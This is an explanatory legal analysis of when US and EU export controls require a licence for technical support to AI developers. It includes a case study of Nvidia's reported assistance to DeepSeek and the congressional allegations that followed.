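Technical support generally doesn't need an export licence, but there are three main exceptions. An engineer may pass on controlled software or know-how while giving advice. The customer may be working for a weapons programme or a military intelligence service, in which case the EAR restrict any help from Americans. Or the chips that need support may have reached the customer unlawfully.

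### When advice carries technology or software

In the EAR, *technology* means information needed to develop, produce, operate, install, maintain or repair an item. Sharing it in a manual, an email or a phone call can be an export. Whether the export needs a licence depends on what the information is about. Most advice on a customer's training code is classed as *EAR99*, the category for items that are subject to the EAR but are not on BIS's control list. A vendor can send EAR99 items to most customers, including most Chinese companies, without a licence. Information on how to design or make an advanced computing chip is on the list, and sending it to China requires a licence.

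Suppose a customer's program keeps stalling while it waits for data. An engineer can advise the customer to read from memory in a different order, which is the kind of advice public programming guides give. If the engineer also describes the unpublished circuit design that causes the stall, that information may be controlled chip technology.

A software patch or library also counts as an item, so the vendor has to classify it and check the destination and the recipient. If the recipient is on the Entity List, the licence requirement usually covers even EAR99 items. The vendor therefore usually needs a licence to email a corrected file to a listed laboratory or to share unpublished know-how with it on a call. Without one, it can share little beyond public material. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly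 transferred sensitive technology to organisations that develop supercomputers in support of China's military, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). Some of what they transferred was design technology rather than a finished product.

An export can also take place inside the United States. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* defines a *deemed export* as sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person in the country. If a Chinese citizen without permanent residence joins a design meeting in California, the vendor has to treat any controlled technology it discusses there as an export to China. This rule affects joint design far more than debugging, which rarely involves anything on the control list.

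Under the EAR, technology and software are generally no longer controlled once they are published so that anyone can obtain them and pass them on freely, as with an open-source library, a tutorial or a talk at an open conference. A vendor may therefore post an optimisation publicly, where Chinese laboratories can read it, even when emailing the same file to one of them instead would need a licence. A vendor could abuse this apparent loophole, but BIS could hardly stop one laboratory from reading what everyone else can read.

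### Helping a weapons programme or a military intelligence service

Under section 744.6 of the EAR, a U.S. person needs a licence to "support" any of the end uses in the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, the government's online text of the section as of 13 August 2026:

- nuclear explosive devices, except in a group of exempt countries;
- missiles, in countries that BIS lists for missile concerns or that are under a full US embargo;
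- chemical or biological weapons, anywhere;
- whole plants for making the precursors of chemical weapons, outside the Australia Group, a club of countries that coordinate controls on such materials;
- military-intelligence end uses and end users in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, and in countries that the United States embargoes or treats as supporters of terrorism.

Most of the definition of *support* concerns moving goods or facilitating their movement. The clause that applies to engineers covers "performing any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" one of these uses. The examples include servicing, selling and financing, so the definition could cover a vendor's investment in a developer as well as its work on the developer's code.

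Before 2021, the wording was narrower, and a U.S. person needed a licence only if they knew the activity would "directly assist" a listed use. An engineer who tuned a laboratory's code could argue that they had directly assisted only the laboratory, even if the laboratory then helped an intelligence service. BIS (2021) replaced "directly assist" with "will support", relying on a statute that authorises controls on activities that "may support" such uses. The change removed most of the basis for the engineer's argument.

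In the phrase "know may assist", "know" has to mean more than awareness that assistance is conceivable. Under the EAR's definition of knowledge, it means at least a high probability, and the vendor needs facts that connect this customer or this model with a listed use. Almost any improvement to a general-purpose model could benefit a military intelligence service. If a Paris developer publishes its model for anyone to download, the Chinese army's intelligence units can download it too. Taken literally, the definition would then require a licence to help that developer debug its code, and nobody appears to read it that way.

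The list is also narrow. Military intelligence, as BIS described it, includes the reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces and national guard, but not infantry divisions or civilian spy agencies. The EAR separately restrict shipments of certain items to ordinary military users in a few countries, but section 744.6 does not stop an American engineer from advising those users.

Technical support might need a licence under laws other than the BIS rules. BIS does not regulate activities that another department already controls, and the State Department's arms rules treat help with weapons and some military training as a "defense service". A vendor asked to tune a targeting model for an armoured vehicle should check the State Department's rules first. A BIS licence would not make the work lawful if another law forbids it.

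An American vendor's foreign branches are U.S. persons. A separately incorporated subsidiary in Shanghai is not a U.S. person, but any American engineer on its staff is. The location of the chips matters less under section 744.6 than under the November 2026 control on data centres. National Law Review points out that the November control does not cover chips in American data centres, because nobody has exported them. Under section 744.6, an engineer who helps a contractor for Chinese military intelligence train a model on rented chips in Virginia still needs a licence.

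Section 744.6 expressly covers servicing equipment for chip factories, but it has no similar provision for AI training. U.S. persons need a licence to install, maintain or repair certain foreign-made equipment for facilities that produce the most advanced chips in China and other D:5 countries. BIS exempts individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries, as long as no D:5 company holds a majority stake. BIS last amended the section in January 2025. The November 2026 rule changed the same part of the EAR. BIS described no change to section 744.6 in its summary of that rule, but a vendor should check the current text before relying on an older copy.

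Applications rarely succeed, because BIS reviews requests to support military intelligence with a presumption of denial and denies requests for support that would make a material contribution to one of the listed weapons programmes. BIS can also notify a particular company that it needs a licence for an activity because that activity "could involve" prohibited support. A vendor that has received no such notice still has to judge for itself whether it needs a licence.

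### Does training a model for a Chinese company count?

The policy statement on chips used to train AI models that BIS (2025) issued on 13 May 2025 has one bullet point on services. It covers a U.S. person who provides any support, or performs any contract, service or employment, knowing that the activity "may assist the training of AI models" for or on behalf of parties headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Read on its own, this bullet point would cover an engineer who helps a Hangzhou company train a customer service chatbot.

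But in the sentence introducing the list, BIS limits it to cases where there is "knowledge" that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The bullet and that sentence can be read together in three ways.

| Reading | When a licence is necessary | Help for a Chinese laboratory with no known military tie |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The vendor knows that it is assisting training for a D:5 company and that the model will have a listed use | No licence |
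| Red flag | As in the narrow reading, but training for a D:5 company obliges the vendor to ask about the use | No licence if the answers are good enough; otherwise apply or decline |
| Broad | The vendor knows that it is assisting training for a D:5 company | Always a licence, which BIS would probably refuse |

The broad reading has some support in the text. BIS begins by saying that access to these chips for training "has the potential to enable" weapons and military-intelligence uses in D:5 countries. Because the definition of support includes anything one knows "may" assist such a use, support for any Chinese training run then seems to qualify. Near the end, BIS also mentions training for D:5 companies as an activity that may trigger a licence requirement, without repeating the limit.

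Even so, the narrow reading is legally better. The introductory sentence governs all three bullets. BIS's companion guidance of the same day twice refers to training for D:5 companies "where such activities may support" weapons or military-intelligence uses. That qualification would be unnecessary if all such training counted. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) also describes the statement as nonregulatory guidance, and the statement rests on section 744.6 and neighbouring sections, which are limited to the listed uses.

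BIS's later conduct supports the same conclusion. In November 2026 it wrote a new rule for data centres that serve Chinese companies, with a threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP and an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. BIS explained that these systems do not pose the same national security threat. Neither the threshold nor the exemption would make much sense if BIS already thought training any model for a Chinese company required a licence.

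The red-flag reading gives the statement an effect that the narrow reading does not, since a vendor that knows of a military-intelligence use already needs a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* takes the statement to mean that providing chips or services to data centres for such training creates a red flag. Morrison Foerster similarly concludes that access to this computing power can be a red flag that a company must resolve or cover with a licence. The legal test stays the same, but a vendor that knows it is helping a Chinese company train a model must now ask about military use instead of waiting for evidence of it.

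Under the broad reading, a vendor would have to withdraw its engineers from every Chinese developer, including firms that make shopping assistants. Under the narrow reading, it could send them anywhere until someone gave it proof. A careful vendor should follow the red-flag reading, which requires a short investigation each time.

BIS may still adopt the broad reading. It now maintains that its 2023 rule already restricted some remote access that many companies thought lawful, so a vendor can't assume that BIS will stick to the reading most favourable to industry. The developer is at risk too, because BIS warned in the policy statement that it may add foreign companies to the Entity List for training models that could support these uses, even if the companies broke no rule.

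### The rule BIS proposed for ordinary armies

BIS knows about the gap for ordinary military users. Congress expanded BIS's authority in December 2022 to cover the activities of U.S. persons relating to foreign military, security and intelligence services in general. BIS (2024) proposed in July 2024 to use that authority.

The proposal would have replaced the restriction on supporting military intelligence with several wider ones. U.S. persons would have needed a licence to support military end users of any D:5 country or Macau, including mercenaries and paramilitary forces, and to support work on military production. The restriction on intelligence services would have extended to civilian agencies and to 45 countries, among them Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Vietnam. BIS gave fairly routine examples, including basic repair of an army's equipment, help for an electronics company developing chips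 that the armed services had ordered, and office IT services for an intelligence agency.

The proposal would have greatly affected AI vendors. If an engineer learns today that a Chinese laboratory's model plans supply routes for the army, that fact alone does not show a use on the section 744.6 list. Under the proposal, the engineer might well have needed a licence, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

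BIS's proposal would also have helped vendors by stating in the definition of support that it excludes activities relating to published material and fundamental research. BIS called this its "longstanding policy", but the current text of section 744.6 states the exclusion only for the chip-making provisions. A vendor that publishes tutorials therefore relies partly on BIS's description of its own policy.

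BIS took comments until 27 September 2024 and has not put the proposal into force. The August 2026 text of section 744.6 still has the old list. In November, BIS gave the data centre rule the number 744.24, which the proposal had reserved for intelligence end users. BIS could revive the proposal under another number, and a vendor signing a multi-year support contract with a customer that sells to an army should allow for that.

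### Working on chips that broke the rules

General Prohibition 10 of the EAR bars anyone from selling, financing, using, storing or otherwise servicing an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. The prohibition attaches to the item, so it applies even if the customer is harmless and the work is routine.

BIS keeps a public list of aircraft covered by the prohibition, and companies may not maintain or repair them. In September 2025 it took eight planes of the Belarusian airline Belavia off the list so that they could receive maintenance. Servers have no such list, but a vendor's own sales records can often serve the same purpose. If an engineer logs in to a cluster in Shenzhen and finds chips that the vendor sold to a company in another country, the engineer should stop work and tell the compliance staff.

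BIS applied the prohibition to AI chips on 13 May 2025 (Akin, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). The guidance covered advanced chips designed or made in China, including Huawei's Ascend series. Mondaq reports that BIS believes using these chips, or engaging in other activities involving them, "risks violating" the EAR, and advises first confirming with the supplier that all necessary authorisations were in effect and remain so.

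The EAR can apply to a Chinese chip because they cover some foreign-made products whose makers relied on certain American technology or equipment. BIS used that rule against the German company Bosch in June 2026 over foreign-made sensors that it had sold to Huawei without a licence. Huawei is on the Entity List, so if a factory needed a licence to make its chips and had none, the violation still attaches to the chips after they leave the factory. For an American vendor, the problem is most likely to arise when a customer runs a mixed cluster and asks for help moving a model between Ascend and Nvidia chips. Running and debugging the code on the Ascend side, unlike tuning the Nvidia side, is the kind of activity BIS warned about.

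The vendor's own chips can cause more difficulty. Suppose a data centre in Kuala Lumpur has 2,000 H200 chips and rents 900 of them to a company headquartered in Beijing. That exceeds the new threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP, which is about 750 chips. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that an existing arrangement like this needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. If the Beijing company rents 1,100 chips, it has 55% of the data centre's computing power. BIS now holds that its 2023 rule already applied to exports where such a company was the main remote user, which WilmerHale reports as using more than 50% of total compute. The vendor's engineer may then be servicing chips that, in BIS's view, were exported without a required licence.

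After BIS issued guidance on unlicensed chips in May 2026, Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explained that data centres holding such chips do not have to stop using or servicing them because of that guidance, "until further notice". It is unclear how far this relief extends. The statement is about data centres and one piece of guidance, so it gives an outside engineer an argument for providing support but no clear permission. A vendor that already knows of a violation should ask BIS before it continues.

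A vendor can also be liable for causing or aiding somebody else's violation. BIS notes that this applies to both foreign and U.S. persons who facilitate unlicensed exports to the prohibited end users. A support engineer could aid a violation without handling any hardware. For example, a cloud company might ask how to split a Chinese customer's training run between two sites so that each appears to fall below the threshold. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an engineer who designs the split while knowing its purpose would be helping the company evade the rule.

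### How the European Union treats technical assistance

European vendors, and American vendors' engineers in Europe, also have to consider Article 8 of Regulation (EU) 2021/821, the EU's law on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The regulation defines technical assistance broadly, expressly including instruction, advice, training and consulting, whether by telephone or online. The EAR instead cover advice through the list of end uses in section 744.6.

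The conditions are narrower in other respects. Article 8 applies to assistance related to items on the EU's control list, so a vendor has to check whether the particular chip or server is on it. For listed items, the vendor needs an authorisation if its national authority has informed it that they are or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for certain military end uses in a country under an arms embargo. If the vendor itself becomes aware of such a use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require an authorisation. Under American law, the vendor has to make that decision itself and is penalised if it gets it wrong.

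Unlike section 744.6, Article 8 can also apply to ordinary armies. But the EU defines military end use largely as making or maintaining listed military equipment, which probably excludes an army's use of a chatbot for paperwork. The EU's arms embargo on China rests on a political declaration from 1989, and national authorities may differ on whether that meets the regulation's definition of an embargo. The regulation exempts public information, basic scientific research, assistance to a group of close partners that includes the United States and Japan, and the minimum help needed to install, run or repair an item already licensed for export. Member states may extend the controls to unlisted items, so licence requirements can differ between countries such as France and the Netherlands.

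### A procedure, and four cases

A vendor can answer the questions in this order, and should answer them again whenever the customer, the model or the place where it runs changes.

1. Has BIS told the vendor that this activity needs a licence? If so, apply or decline.
2. Will the customer receive any unpublished software or technology? If so, classify it, and check the destination, the recipient and the nationality of anyone who will see controlled technology.
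3. Which chips will the engineer work on, and does the vendor know of a violation connected with them? If it does, stop and ask BIS.
4. Does the vendor know that the help may benefit a weapons programme or a military intelligence service on the section 744.6 list? If so, it needs a licence. If the user is an ordinary army, check the State Department's rules.
5. Will the help assist training for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, even through an intermediary? If so, ask what the model is for and who will use it, and go ahead only if the answers resolve the concern.
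6. Does the law of the country where the engineer works require anything more?

A vendor that posts a public guide to reducing the memory a training run needs does not need a licence and has no reason to check who downloads it. The guide is outside the controls on technology because anyone can read it and pass it on, and section 744.6 does not apply because the vendor knows nothing about any particular reader. If a reader in Beijing then emails the author with a question about its own cluster, the vendor is helping a particular customer and should go through the steps. Writing a guide at the request of a known military-intelligence contractor would also be risky, even if the vendor then published it.

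*Debugging for a French start-up.* The start-up's training run freezes because some GPUs are waiting for results that others never send. An engineer logs in, finds the fault and supplies a patch. The patch is ordinary software, France is a close export-control partner, and the start-up bought its chips through normal channels. Only step 5 requires the engineer to ask a question at the start of the job, which is whose model the start-up is training. If the model is for the start-up's own product, the engineer can proceed without a licence. If it is for a client in Shenzhen, the vendor is assisting training on behalf of a D:5 company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the November rule also extends to data centres whose non-Chinese customers train models for Chinese companies.

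Suppose a Chinese laboratory with no known military tie asks a chip vendor to make its kernels run faster. A *kernel* is a small program that performs one operation on the GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. The laboratory is not on the Entity List and no listed company owns it, so the vendor can probably send the new code without a licence, provided that the engineer reveals nothing unpublished about the chip's design. The laboratory should also be able to explain how it got its chips. If they are H200s in China, there ought to be a BIS licence, because BIS only began to consider such sales case by case in January 2026.

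Whether the vendor needs a licence then depends on the May 2025 statement, which requires one on the broad reading but not on the narrow one. The sensible course is to treat the request as a red flag and ask who will use the model, whether the laboratory has contracts with the armed forces or their research institutes, and whether its senior staff also work for either. If the answers are specific and match public records, the vendor can reasonably proceed without a licence and keep the answers on file. If the laboratory refuses to answer, the vendor should apply for a licence or decline. A vendor that wants more certainty can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, although the laboratory may finish training the model before the opinion arrives.

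Suppose a newspaper reports that the Chinese army uses the same laboratory's model. The vendor should suspend the work that day and find out exactly what the report claims. If the report names a military intelligence unit and the evidence is credible, the vendor now knows that further tuning may benefit a listed end user. It needs a licence, which BIS will presumably refuse. If the report describes an army hospital that uses the model to summarise patient records, section 744.6 does not clearly apply, because the hospital is neither a weapons programme nor an intelligence service.

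Most reports will be vaguer than either of these. An article might say only that "military units" have adopted the model, and a general-purpose model that is popular across an army is likely to reach its intelligence branch as well. The vendor can't dismiss that possibility just because the article doesn't mention intelligence. It has to ask the laboratory and check the procurement records behind the story. If it still can't rule out a military-intelligence use, it should apply for a licence before any engineer resumes work. Nvidia's support for DeepSeek is a real case that raises the same question.

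Section 744.6 depends on what the vendor knew when it gave the help. An article published in March does not make tuning that the engineer finished in February unlawful, unless somebody at the vendor already knew in February what the article revealed. A bug fix for the same kernels in April would be a new service, and the vendor would have the article on file when it provided the fix.

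## Judging a past case: Nvidia and DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company that High-Flyer, a quantitative trading firm, spun off in July 2023. Its cheap and freely downloadable models shook stock markets early in 2025. Chinese military units reportedly started using them over the next year, and John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House China committee, then accused Nvidia of helping to build them. Both the rules and the public evidence changed between the help and the accusation, so whether Nvidia acted properly depends on the date.

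### The letter and the records it quotes

Moolenaar wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 28 January 2026, after his committee obtained documents from Nvidia. The House Select Committee on China (2026) has posted the four-page letter, which quotes the documents only in fragments.

Moolenaar's main charge is that Nvidia's "technology development personnel" helped DeepSeek train far more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". He quotes an internal Nvidia report: "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". DeepSeek released V3, a language model, in December 2024. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips. Moolenaar infers that Nvidia's support let DeepSeek get near-frontier performance from weakened chips and so undermined the export controls.

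His second charge concerns distribution. Nvidia proposed "offering DeepSeek as an NVIDIA NIM", a ready-made package that lets a business run a model on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also described using R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, to write GPU kernels automatically. Moolenaar worries about the businesses that install such a model. He cites tests by the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on subjects Beijing considers sensitive, but could not establish why.

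Moolenaar concedes that DeepSeek was on no US blacklist, that it operated openly as a business, and that nothing in the public record "flagged it as a military contractor," so Nvidia gave it standard technical support. He uses this to support his argument. Because China's policy of *military-civil fusion* shares technology between companies and the armed forces, he reasons that nobody can reliably tell a civilian Chinese AI company from a military one. He concludes that Commerce should strictly enforce the military-use certificates for the H200, even if sales to China stop.

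The quotations supporting the main charge are weaker than they look, because both appear word for word in DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The sentence about GPU hours is in the abstract. A few pages later, DeepSeek credits its low training costs to its own "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". Bloomberg Law reported that phrase as Nvidia's description, but the Nvidia employee who wrote it was probably copying from a public paper. That leaves Moolenaar's statement, in his own words, that Nvidia's records show its staff helping. His statement may well be accurate, but the fragments he quotes do not show what the engineers did, how long they spent on it or how much difference it made.

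### What 2.788 million GPU hours covers

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. The arithmetic is simple:

2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours ≈ 57 days

2,788,000 × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

The figure is also consistent with the rest of DeepSeek's report. DeepSeek needed 180,000 GPU hours per trillion *tokens* (the word fragments a model reads) and trained on 14.8 trillion of them, which gives 2.664 million hours. Extending the length of text V3 can handle took another 119,000 hours, and the final tuning took 5,000.

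The $5.6 million total covers only the official training run. DeepSeek excludes its earlier research and its *ablation* experiments, in which developers remove one part of a design to measure what it contributes. The total also leaves out salaries, data and the price of buying the chips. Renting the same 2,048 chips for a full year at $2 an hour each would cost about $36 million, so a few months of experiments on that cluster would have cost more than the official run.

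Moolenaar introduces the records as showing how Nvidia let DeepSeek "dramatically improve R1", but the GPU hours he cites are for V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1's own training used 512 H800s for about 198 hours and then about 80, plus 5,000 GPU hours, for a total of roughly 147,000 GPU hours, or 5% of V3's total. Training V3 with less compute does reduce the total compute needed for R1, because R1 starts from V3, but Moolenaar quotes nothing about help with R1's own training. Six months earlier, in *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025), his House Select Committee on China had called the H20, another Nvidia chip made for China, instrumental in enabling R1. Both claims could be true, since the H20's memory suits it to running a finished model, but together they make it harder to tell what the committee thinks was decisive.

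### How much of the efficiency came from Nvidia

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar quality that took 11 times as many GPU hours to train (30.84 million), on the better H100. The comparison relies on DeepSeek's own figure for V3, which some people doubt.

One design choice, which DeepSeek had already tested in its previous model, V2, is large enough to account for nearly all of the gap. V3 is a *mixture of experts*, a model split into many parts of which only a few work on any one token. It has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) but uses only 37 billion per token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. Llama therefore uses about 11 times as many parameters per token, which is close to the size of the gap. The close match is partly luck, since V3 saved time by calculating with less precise numbers and lost time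 moving data between its experts.

DeepSeek also published the methods it used to get more out of the H800:

- It did most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. The H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when it added up the products, and in a test on random matrices the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's engineers worked around this by regularly moving partial sums to another part of the chip that adds more precisely.
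- The links inside a server were about three times as fast as those between servers. DeepSeek therefore let each token use experts on at most four servers, and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data.
- Communication would have taken about as long as computation, so DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that does both at once.

DeepSeek uses "co-design" to mean that its engineers shaped the model and software around chips they already had, which does not require the manufacturer to take part. They also say they wrote their training framework from scratch. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) again presents V3 as an example of designing hardware and software together, and recommends changes for the next generation of chips.

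Nvidia's visible contribution is the chips, the networking and some public software. DeepSeek cites CUTLASS, an open-source Nvidia library for matrix multiplication, and criticises the low-precision default in another Nvidia tool. Its list of contributors and acknowledgements does not mention Nvidia, but this proves little because companies often don't thank their suppliers. The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek for tech advice* reports that Lee Kai-fu, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, said Huang had visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers technical questions. Lee did not say when. The visit fits Nvidia's explanation to the committee that it worked with DeepSeek partly to improve its own products.

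If Nvidia's private help made the V3 run 50% faster, which is a generous assumption, then without it the run would have needed 4.2 million GPU hours. It would have taken 85 days instead of 57 and cost $2.8 million more at the same rental price, which DeepSeek could almost certainly have managed. The help would have mattered far more if it had fixed a problem that would otherwise have stopped the run, such as unstable low-precision training. The committee has Nvidia's documents and could settle the point by publishing them. On the evidence so far, Moolenaar's claim that Nvidia's support "enabled" DeepSeek to reach the frontier is too strong, but claiming that it made no difference would also be a guess.

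### Military use, and what Nvidia replied

Moolenaar cites two think-tank reports as evidence of military use of DeepSeek's models. He cites the first, a March 2025 report from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, for non-combat use in military hospitals and units that plan defence mobilisation. The second, an October 2025 report from the Jamestown Foundation, drew on Chinese military procurement records. Moolenaar cites those records and state media as showing that the armed forces were adopting and testing DeepSeek-based tools for wider use in command and intelligence work. He adds that police forces were building the models into surveillance systems.

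Procurement records are good evidence that military units wanted these tools, but weaker evidence that the tools work in the field, since a tender or trial may not lead to a working tool. The reports, as Moolenaar summarises them, also do not establish that DeepSeek itself worked for the army. Anyone can download its models, so a hospital or defence contractor could install one without telling the company.

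The most serious allegation came from a senior State Department official, who told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to get advanced chips. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek* (2026) repeats the claim. If it is true, DeepSeek actively supplied the military and intelligence services rather than only releasing a popular model for download. But the official was unnamed, and the article gives no supporting evidence.

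The committee's press release the next day, *Moolenaar: Nvidia Products Used by DeepSeek, People's Liberation Army* (2026), went further than the letter by describing Nvidia products as "then procured by" the Chinese army. According to the letter, military units acquired DeepSeek's model, but the letter does not show the army buying the Nvidia chips on which DeepSeek trained it.

The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* reports Nvidia's reply that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military, with millions to spare. Nvidia added that it would make no more sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology than for the American military to use Chinese technology. Mint's *US Select Committee alleges Nvidia's AI tech is ‘powering Chinese military’* reports that Nvidia also told the news agency AFP that the administration's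 critics were unintentionally helping foreign competitors.

The statement neither confirms nor denies that Nvidia's engineers helped. It also doesn't address Moolenaar's complaint, which was about DeepSeek's model, because an army with plenty of Chinese chips could run the model on those chips.

### The same support at four dates

After the United States restricted the H100 in October 2022, Nvidia could sell the H800 in China without a licence until BIS extended the controls to it in October 2023. DeepSeek had existed for only about three months by then, so it either bought its 2,048 chips quickly or got them some other way, perhaps from High-Flyer. Its report does not give a purchase date. Any chips that reached China before the change were exported lawfully. If some arrived later without a licence, an Nvidia engineer who knew this and worked on the cluster would have broken the rule against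 servicing unlawfully exported items. Moolenaar quotes nothing that suggests this happened.

The Standard reports that the documents cover Nvidia's activities in 2024. Nvidia then needed a licence only if it passed on controlled technology or knew that its help might benefit a weapons programme or a military intelligence service. Moolenaar's concession about the public record is strong evidence against such knowledge. Private knowledge would also count, but the committee had Nvidia's documents, and Moolenaar had good reason to quote any line that showed it. It is harder to rule out that Nvidia passed on controlled technology. DeepSeek wrote parts of V3's software in PTX, a language close to the chip's machine code, and an engineer helping at that level could easily start explaining unpublished details of the hardware. The quoted records do not show whether anyone did.

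From 13 May 2025, a careful vendor had to treat helping any Chinese company with training as a red flag. The report about military hospitals was already public by then. Nvidia would therefore have had to ask DeepSeek about military use before helping any further. The documents date from 2024, so they cannot show whether Nvidia was still helping DeepSeek then.

The material about R1 must be later, since DeepSeek released that model in January 2025, but it is not evidence that Nvidia helped with training. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. Nvidia could package the model, or use it to write its own kernels, without giving DeepSeek any technical help.

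The October 2025 report was more serious because it concerned intelligence work and not only hospitals. A vendor that knew of that report and of the State Department official's claim, and kept tuning DeepSeek's code without getting convincing answers, would have had a weak defence. The warning grew stronger in June 2026, when Reuters revealed that a committee of US agencies had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, though Commerce had never published the listing. An unpublished decision does not bind vendors, but a prudent vendor would have planned for the listing to take effect at any time.

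In November 2026, the research group Unemployment Labs reported that the weights of DeepSeek's V4 models carry traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need US approval for export to China. Barik explains in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips* that the type of chip that generates a model's starting values leaves a pattern, some of which survives training. The researchers tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. It identifies only the chips that generated the starting values, and it cannot show whether they were in China or whether anyone broke the law. If DeepSeek asks an engineer for help today, the engineer should find out, before logging in, where the cluster is and how DeepSeek got access to it.

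### What Washington and Nvidia have done since

Moolenaar asked Commerce for a briefing by 13 February 2026. He also recommended guidance on keeping military users away from H200s and restrictions on Chinese AI models in the United States. Neither recommendation would regulate engineering help, although most of his evidence is about it. Commerce did not immediately comment and appears to have taken no public action against Nvidia over DeepSeek.

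DeepSeek also remains off the Entity List. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that on 23 November 2026 Commerce added companies to the list for the first time since October 2025. Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* names the seven companies, which include Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba but not DeepSeek.

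By then Congress was focused on Megaspeed. Newspapers had reported that US intelligence officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing calls the allegation baseless. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted on 11 November, senators told Commerce, the State Department and the White House to preserve their records on exports of Nvidia's chips to China. A day later the senior Democrats on two tax committees opened an investigation into export approvals for Chinese companies with military ties, according to their letter posted by the Senate Finance Committee (2026).

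Three Republican House chairmen, including Moolenaar, asked Huang, Nvidia's general counsel and Kessler to appear before Congress. They also called for Congress to pass the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). These bills mainly concern chip sales, chip tracking, chipmaking equipment and rented computing power, respectively.

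Huang stepped down for two weeks in November. He returned on the day of the new listings, when Nvidia's board said that his return posed no national security risk. The company has set up an export control committee but has not announced new limits on what its engineers may do for Chinese developers.

### Legality, foreseeability and policy

Nvidia's 2024 support was probably lawful. That judgement would change if the unpublished documents showed that its engineers shared controlled chip technology, knew that DeepSeek's chips had arrived unlawfully, or knew of a military-intelligence customer. Any help after May 2025 would need to be judged separately, and there is too little evidence to do that.

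Nvidia's position is weaker on foreseeability. By 2024 anyone in the industry could have predicted that a strong Chinese model, free to download, would reach the Chinese armed forces in some form. BIS had explained the year before that it restricted these chips because of the military value of the models trained on them. But Nvidia could not easily have predicted a particular use by a particular unit, and export law generally depends on that kind of knowledge. Refusing to help also would not have kept such models from the armed forces, which could download Llama too.

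Moolenaar's claim that nobody can tell civilian Chinese companies from military ones does not help his case against Nvidia, because a vendor can hardly be at fault for failing to do the impossible. He also overstates the claim, since the Jamestown Foundation's researchers found signs of military use in procurement records. A vendor that checks such records regularly has some chance of noticing such use. The fair criticism of Nvidia would be that it did not ask, but the quoted records do not show whether it did.

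The arrangement made little sense as policy. Washington limited the chips that Chinese developers could have but left American engineers free to help them get more out of those chips. Nvidia did benefit, partly by getting a close look at the weaknesses of its own hardware, and its help probably saved DeepSeek weeks rather than years. But if the aim was to slow Chinese frontier AI, the government had no reason to ignore that help.

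The rule BIS proposed in 2024 would not have closed this gap, because it depended on military or intelligence users and DeepSeek was not known to have any. To cover this case, a rule would have to depend on where the developer has its headquarters and how much computing power it uses. BIS now has such a rule for rented chips, and V3's 2,048 H800s would be nearly three times its threshold if an H800 counts the same as an H100. It might be enough to require vendors to notify BIS before their engineers give hands-on help with training above that threshold, since few Chinese developers work at that scale and BIS could object where it had reason to. Commerce could also publish the listing that officials reportedly approved in 2025, so that vendors would not have to work out DeepSeek's status from think-tank reports and leaks.

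## Finding out who uses a customer's data centre

A Chinese developer does not need to own chips to train a model like V3. Suppose a cloud company in Milan buys 5,000 H100s from an American vendor. The company is Italian-owned and answers all the vendor's questions, and the chips arrive at the address on the form. It then rents 1,000 of them to a company in Hangzhou, which could not have bought them without a licence. The Hangzhou engineers log in, upload their data and download a finished model. The vendor's file on the Italian buyer is still accurate, but it no longer shows who is using the chips.

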